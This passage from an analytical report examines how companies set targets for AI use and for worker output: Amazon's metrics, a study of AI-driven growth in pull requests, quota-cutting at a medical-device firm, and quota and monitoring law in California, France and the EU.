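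Padding and the cost of ordinary use need different remedies. A usage cap reduces both, but it also cuts off engineers who are working on hard problems. Software that sends easy requests to cheaper models lowers the cost of routine emails, but an employee who wants a high token count can still send more requests. Without the leaderboard, employees have no reason to pad, but the emails cost as much as before.

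Amazon kept some of its measures. It wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and it now also tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. In an October 2026 memo to its software engineers, it called token use, tool adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" metrics, but defended using them with judgement because they had so far correlated well with results (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*). That correlation is weak support for pressing engineers to raise the numbers. Productive teams may simply use more AI, and the correlation may not hold under heavier pressure, as Goodhart's law suggests.

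The memo's advice on how to use the numbers is more promising. It tells managers to ask the teams that use AI least why they don't find it useful, and to check whether the teams that use it most are delivering more. It also asks engineers who find that AI doesn't help with a task to write down why and tell their manager, which gives them a way to object to the metric. The memo calls this a finding rather than a failing. But it doesn't say whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions, and people who doubted Amazon's earlier assurance may hesitate to go on record as light users.

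### Twice as much code

A demanding target seems to have increased real work at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a possible sign that the earlier change was faulty, did not rise.

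The easiest way to game this target would be to split one change into several, which would make pull requests smaller. Instead, the median grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The timing also counts against gaming, because pressure from the announcement would have affected everyone at about the same time, and output barely changed then. It rose when each developer started using AI, and kept rising for months.

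None of these checks measures what the extra code achieved. AI tools may also write longer code for the same job. If a change that used to take 60 lines now takes 120, a developer can split it into two pull requests of the usual 60 lines. He et al. regard their results as evidence against gaming, but not as proof that the added code was valuable.

Reversals are also a limited measure of quality, because people reverse a change only after someone notices a fault. As the number of pull requests tripled and the number of reviewers grew by half, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% of pull requests to 84%. It may have caught some of what people missed, but slow-growing problems, such as code that is hard to maintain, would not show up in the reversals for years.

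AI also caused only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same months and estimate a gain of about 46% from AI at the level of use reached by April 2026, though some of their stricter methods give lower estimates. The figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 the following April, and the token cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold. A count of merged pull requests leaves out both this spending and the thinner review.

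### From code to software that people use

A pull request is also several steps away from a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at each step for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work on their own.

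| Measure | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. An employer counting lines of code would conclude that AI had transformed its business, while one counting releases would see a moderate improvement.

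Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the steps that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model has a single step, with equal weight on each input:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

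The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. Multiplying code by 2.8 without adding effort raises output to 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. Once code has grown 2.8-fold, a higher target for code would add almost nothing to output, so an employer that wants more finished software should reward reviewing.

This gap can arise without gaming, because developers working in good faith can produce far more code than their colleagues can turn into products. He and colleagues had no release records, so the company that doubled its pull requests may have shipped much less than twice as much software.

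Releases can also rise without an increase in use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, with little change in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Downloads and ratings also don't cover software that companies write for internal use or sell to other businesses, so the marketplace data are weak evidence about a firm like the one He and colleagues studied.

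### When a lower target works better than more checks

The medical-device company could have kept its quota of 200 and had software reject the padding. Suppose an employee has 80 useful questions a month and needs 15 seconds to send a copied query but a minute to invent a new one.

| | Padded queries | Time spent on padding |
|---|---|---|
| Quota of 200, no checks | 120 | 30 minutes |
| Quota of 200, software rejects repeats | 120 | 2 hours |
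| Quota of 100, no checks | 20 | 5 minutes |

The check makes padding take four times as long, but it doesn't give the employee more questions worth asking. It also makes padding harder to tell from real use. A lower quota is better here because the old one was higher than the number of useful questions.

Checks on gaming work better when workers have plenty of useful work to do instead. When the bank call centre stopped its agents from hanging up on customers, they spent the time answering callers who were waiting. The software developers probably had plenty to do as well, since there are usually more bugs to fix and features to build than time allows. That may be one reason they reached a demanding target without obvious padding. Their target also helped, because it counted something closer to a finished product and was a goal for the whole organisation rather than a quota with fines for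 individuals.

An employer seldom knows how many useful queries a job contains, and the number varies by job. A research engineer might have 300 a month and an administrator 20, so a single quota of 200 would not affect the engineer but would force the administrator to pad. An easy way to find out whether a quota is too high is to lower it in a few branches. If use falls while sales and other results hold up, much of the lost use was probably worth little. This test requires only totals, whereas checking for padding requires software that reads what employees type.

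Lowering a quota has a drawback if the pressure was getting people to try something useful. The cut doesn't seem to have deterred new users at the medical-device company, where the number of first-time users rose briefly after branches lowered the quota. But *When Less Is More* can't show whether an initial quota of 100 would have attracted as many people as 200 did, or whether 50 would now be better than 100. Nearly a fifth of queries were still padding at the lower quota, so there was probably room to cut further. If the purpose is to get people past the first few attempts, the quota could also expire after two or three months.

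Lowering a target helps less when the harm is to something nobody measures. Fewer pull requests would have given the software company's reviewers more time, but its managers still wouldn't have known how carefully anyone was reading the code. He and colleagues recommend combining the output target with targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly they review it.

The medical-device company began to correct its quota after employees complained. Their complaints reached headquarters within three months, and the employees were right about the quota before anyone had analysed the queries. But the cut was slow to reach the branches, and employees in 15 of them worked under the old quota for at least another five months. Headquarters could have prevented this by announcing the cut as formally as it had announced the quota, and by displaying the current target next to each employee's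 running total.

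## Quota laws and union contracts: who may see and contest a target

The medical-device company cut its quota because employees complained and headquarters chose to act. If headquarters had refused, the employees would have had no obvious way to force a change. Quota laws and union contracts are meant to give workers one, usually starting with a right to know the target. California passed the first American law on warehouse quotas in 2021, and it took effect in January 2022.

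### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 701* (2021) covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. It defines a quota as a required speed or amount of work within a set time that workers can be punished for missing. Clearing every package off a moving conveyor belt also counts as a quota, even without an hourly number, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*.

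Employers must give each new hire a written description of each quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the possible penalty. The section on notice doesn't mention later changes, which is a gap where software revises targets every week. But another section bars employers from punishing anyone for missing an undisclosed quota, so an employer that raises a quota without telling workers probably can't enforce the new figure.

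The law also bars quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet (including the walk there) or following safety laws. Suppose a worker can handle 240 items an hour and her employer demands 1,920 in eight paid hours. Two ten-minute rest breaks and 15 minutes for the toilet leave her 445 minutes, enough for 1,780 items. She could reach 1,920 only by giving up all 35 minutes, so the quota is unlawful.

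A quota of 1,780 would pass this test even if working at 240 items an hour for years would injure her back. No California safety rule appears to cap the number of items an hour, so she would have to show that the pace broke some other safety rule. Washington state's labour department failed to prove that Amazon's pace was hazardous, and a single worker would find that even harder to prove.

One provision requires employers to count time spent complying with safety rules as productive, so a picker who stops for four minutes to follow a required procedure shouldn't fall behind. In the multitask model's terms, the proxy now includes some of the worker's care, but only the care that a safety rule requires.

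A worker who believes a quota made her miss a break or violate a safety rule can request a description of her quotas and her own speed data for the past 90 days. The employer has 21 days to comply. She has no right to her colleagues' data, so she can't check a ranking that put her among the slowest 5%. State investigators can demand that data after a complaint.

If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a complaint, or of her first request for data that year, the law presumes retaliation. The employer then has to show it had another reason, perhaps by producing an earlier warning for the same problem. The presumption doesn't cover a worker who complains in January and loses her job in June.

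### The fine on Amazon

In May 2024 California's Labor Commissioner cited Amazon for failing to give workers written quotas at two warehouses east of Los Angeles. 404 Media counted 46,697 violations at one and 12,320 at the other, at $100 each, for a total of $5,901,700. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reported that the violations affected nearly 3,000 workers. That is about 20 violations and $2,000 per worker, presumably because the state counted the same failure once for each pay period.

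The California Department of Industrial Relations' announcement, *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California's Warehouse Quotas* (2024), attributes the fine to Amazon's failure to give workers written notice of their quotas. Fortune (2024) instead described the allegation as working employees so hard that it endangered them. Amazon could apparently have avoided the fine by putting the same expected rates in writing.

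Amazon argued that it had no quotas to disclose because it evaluated workers against their peers. Under a ranking, a worker who handles 255 items an hour is safe in a week when the cut-off is 250 but falls short when it rises to 260. The employer can't tell her the cut-off in advance, but it could publish the rule and last week's cut-off. The commissioner replied that a pace workers must keep to avoid discipline is a quota under the law. In a statement quoted by Athrappully (2024), Carrie Stone, who worked at one of the two warehouses, said she had received a written warning for missing her rate by one point and "didn't even know what the target was."

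Amazon appealed, and the commissioner told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that her office would defend the citation at a hearing. No ruling appears to be public, so it remains unsettled whether an employer can avoid the law by ranking workers against one another.

California fined five companies or other entities a total of $7.8 million under the law between September 2023 and June 2024, according to a worker group cited by Athrappully. Amazon's fine made up about three-quarters of that. The law also affected employers that weren't fined. The commissioner said her office had contacted more than 1,000 employers and let those breaking the law correct their practices before fining them. She said Amazon had "declined to engage".

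New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. Senator Ed Markey introduced a federal bill, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, in May 2024. It would also have required the federal workplace safety agency to write an ergonomics standard, which could have limited the pace of work more directly than a duty to disclose quotas. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025, and Congress has not enacted a later version.

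### Whether injuries fell

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of California's law on injuries. Amazon's recorded injury rate fell between 2021 and 2023, but that rate covers the whole country, and most states had no such law. A better test would compare changes in injury rates at California warehouses with changes at similar warehouses in states without a quota law. Researchers could also compare companies just above and just below the law's threshold of 100 workers at a single warehouse, leaving out companies that are covered anyway because they employ 1,000 across the state.

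Either comparison would need to account for when employers started to comply. The state was still finding missing notices two years after the law took effect, so a disappointing result for 2022 and 2023 might reflect weak compliance. A disclosed quota can also require the same pace of work as a secret one.

The law uses injury data to direct enforcement. If a site's injury rate reaches 1.5 times the warehousing average, state safety or workers' compensation officials must notify the commissioner, who decides whether to investigate. This trigger could expose a harmful quota that no worker has complained about, but it also gives employers another reason not to record injuries.

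### The French dispute over scanning too fast

In December 2023 France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) over how it measured its workers. In *Employee monitoring* (2024), the CNIL objected to three indicators drawn from workers' scanners and to Amazon's practice of keeping detailed data on every worker for 31 days.

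One indicator, the "Stow Machine Gun", flagged an error if a worker shelving goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon reasoned that very quick scans are more likely to be mistakes. The flag could have caught the American stowers who scanned one book ten times in a row. The indicator was one of the grounds for the CNIL's privacy fine against Amazon. The CNIL considered it excessive because it monitored storage work to the nearest second, when Amazon already had many other ways to check quality.

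The other two indicators recorded interruptions, "idle time" for gaps of ten minutes or more and "latency" for gaps of one to ten minutes. The regulator thought workers might have to justify any pause, however short.

In response, Amazon promised to switch off the fast-scan flag and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30, according to SecurityWeek. It also appealed, and in December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful and reduced the fine to €15 million, as ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026) summarises.

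According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that the fast-scan flag identified possible errors and didn't require anyone to work at a particular speed. It accepted the idle-time indicator because only a long gap triggered it. It found that the latency indicator covered only the periods immediately before and after scheduled breaks, much narrower than the constant monitoring the regulator had described.

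The court still found it unlawful to keep every indicator for 31 days, because Amazon hadn't shown why each of its purposes required that. This protects workers from a manager who searches a month of scans for a reason to punish them. But workers who want to challenge a target also need records, which is why California gives them 90 days of their own data. The CNIL suggested that weekly totals were enough for appraisals. An employer could keep the totals and give each worker a copy of the detailed data before deleting it.

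Neither French decision limited how many items an hour Amazon could expect from workers. The regulator accepted that the company's high performance targets could justify using scanners to manage the business.

### European rules for platforms and AI

The EU's platform work directive, adopted in 2024, regulates decision-making by software in more detail. It applies to platforms that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing companies. Most of its rules on software also protect the self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so there is little experience of it in practice.

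Platforms must tell workers what kinds of decisions their automated systems make, the main factors in those decisions, and how much weight each factor gets. They must do this by a worker's first day and again before any change that affects working conditions. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. A worker can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

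A delivery rider's app might give him 34 minutes for a trip that takes 37 if he obeys traffic rules. He could learn that past delivery times affect the deadline, and if the platform suspended him for lateness, he could have the suspension reviewed. A successful review would restore his account, but the next order might again allow 34 minutes.

The deadline could also fall under a different rule, which bars platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health. Platforms must also assess the risk of accidents and take preventive measures. But these safety rules protect only employees, so a rider classed as self-employed would first have to establish that he is an employee. The directive makes that easier by presuming employment when the facts show that the platform controls the work. Courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue.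 In its 2021 guidance, China was more specific about the target and told platforms not to assess riders by the strictest algorithm.

The EU's AI Act applies to ordinary workplaces too. It classes AI as high-risk if an employer uses it to decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on someone's behaviour or traits, or evaluate performance. From December 2027 (postponed from August 2026), employers will have to tell workers before using such a system and assign competent people to oversee it. Workers will be able to ask how the system contributed to a decision that seriously affects them, but the Act doesn't give them a right to a lower target.

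The Act also covers only AI, and the OECD points out that many algorithmic management tools don't use AI. A program that applies a manager's fixed rule, such as a warning for anyone below 250 scans an hour, would probably fall outside the Act, even though it could do as much harm as a trained model.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidance, the ban does not cover analysis of written text. A call centre could therefore be barred from scoring an agent's tone of voice but still allowed to score the mood of a transcript.

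The table compares these rules with Germany's Works Constitution Act, which gives elected works councils a say over performance pay and monitoring technology.

| Rule | What workers can find out | What they can contest | Whether it reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 701 | The quota and their own speed data | Punishment under a secret or unlawful quota | Yes, if it prevents breaks, toilet use or compliance with safety law |
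| GDPR, as applied in the French case | How the employer uses their data | Excessive monitoring and storage | No |
| EU platform work directive | The main factors and their weight | Individual decisions | Possibly, through the ban on undue pressure |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | That the system is in use and its role in a decision | Little beyond the explanation | No |
| German Works Constitution Act | What the works council needs for its role | Piece and bonus rates, and monitoring technology | Yes, where the target determines pay |

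German employers need the works council's agreement on piece rates and bonus rates, and an arbitration panel decides if the two sides can't agree. Workers therefore have a say before a rate takes effect, rather than having to prove it unlawful after someone misses it. The council has less power over targets that don't affect pay, but it can still negotiate over the software that measures performance.

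### Does law explain the gap between America and Europe?

American employers use software to punish workers far more often than European employers do, according to the OECD's survey of managers, as reported in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026). The European figures are averages for France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

| Share of firms using software to | United States | Europe | Japan |
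|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% | – |
| Monitor the speed of work | 72% | 15% | – |
| Evaluate workers in any of four ways | 90% | 35% | 11% |

Stan attributes the gap to law and says the OECD does too. But the OECD's own summary lists regulation as only one possible reason firms avoid the more consequential tools, along with the attitudes of firms and workers and negotiations between them.

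The newest European laws can't be the cause, because managers answered the survey between June and August 2024, before the EU had adopted the platform directive and before the AI Act's workplace duties applied. The GDPR, in force since 2018, could have discouraged some firms, but Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes the regulation's enforcement in workplaces as fragmented and inadequate.

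EU law can't easily explain why Japanese firms resemble European ones. Among firms with any evaluation software, about 74% of American firms use it to sanction workers, compared with 11% in Europe and 9% in Japan, though Japanese firms use much less management software overall. Dismissal law might explain this better, because employers in Japan and the four European countries generally need a good reason to fire someone, while most American employers don't. But an employer that has to justify a dismissal might also want more software records as evidence, so dismissal law could instead increase the use of software to sanction workers.

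American firms are about 17 times as likely as European ones to use software to sanction workers, and more than six times as likely to use it to reward them. The gap in rewards is another reason to doubt that rules against automated punishment explain the whole difference. American managers seem to favour software for evaluation for some more general reason, and law may then widen the gap in sanctions.

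The reasons firms gave for having none of the tools fit this mixed explanation. The most common was cost. The second most common was resistance from staff in Europe and Japan, and a lack of skills in the United States. Some of the difference may also come from how managers understood the questions. More than three-quarters of American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools, which is surprisingly high. Comparing disciplinary records from the same company's American and European sites would be more convincing than relying on managers' answers.

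### What a union contract can add

A union contract can cover one workplace's target in more detail than a law that has to suit thousands of workplaces. It can require notice before the employer installs software, restrict discipline based on the results, or let the union challenge the target. In joint time study, for example, a union can retime the job and take a dispute to arbitration.

There is less evidence about whether workers use such clauses. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* surveyed unionized American workers in 2026 about their experience with contract provisions on these tools. Asking members is more informative than reading the contracts, because a clause is of little use if nobody knows about it or dares to invoke it. But workers may not know whether a clause or something else changed their target.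 The contracts also leave out most of the workforce, since fewer than one in ten private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union.

In Europe, the union federation UNI Europa counts 23 agreements that mention algorithmic management, according to Euronews (2025). A mention may only be a promise to discuss the subject. Unions also lack the money to hire experts who could examine the software. The platform directive addresses this by letting workers' representatives bring in an expert, whom the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

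Without a union contract, consultation may also fail to reach the workers themselves. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, published by TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, says that the 63% of firms reporting consultation mainly consulted managers. A manager may know that workers dislike a target without knowing which movement makes it painful. TUAC also cites Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions.

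### Cost, trade secrets and easier gaming

Employers object that such rules cost too much. BusinessEurope's *Algorithmic management at work* (2023), a position paper from a European employers' federation, warns about regulatory burden, says the EU should carefully assess whether it needs new legislation, and prefers a code of ethical principles. The cost depends heavily on the rule. California requires employers to write down quotas they already enforce and to copy data they already hold, and employers that don't monitor speed don't have to provide any data. Having a person review thousands of automated decisions would cost more, though a platform that makes many mistakes would also gain more from finding them.

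A second objection is that disclosure could reveal trade secrets. It is hard to justify keeping a quota of 250 items an hour secret from the workers who have to meet it. The objection is stronger for the formula behind the quota, since a delivery platform's formula could help a rival. The platform could still tell riders the main factors and let an independent expert check the full formula under a confidentiality agreement. Riders would have to trust the expert's conclusion, but that is better than no check.

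Disclosure can also make gaming easier. Many employees at the medical-device company knew their quota and stopped as soon as they reached it. But secrecy doesn't reliably prevent gaming. Amazon workers exchanged scanner tricks online while the company denied having fixed quotas, and a worker who doesn't know the target may pad her count further to be safe.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the checks that catch gaming than for the targets themselves. Now that the French decisions have made the 1.25-second threshold public, a stower could avoid the flag by leaving 1.3 seconds between scans. Over ten scans, this would add only 2.7 seconds compared with scanning at one-second intervals. As with call-centre scores, an employer could disclose the standard and keep secret only what it will check, such as which shelves it recounts.
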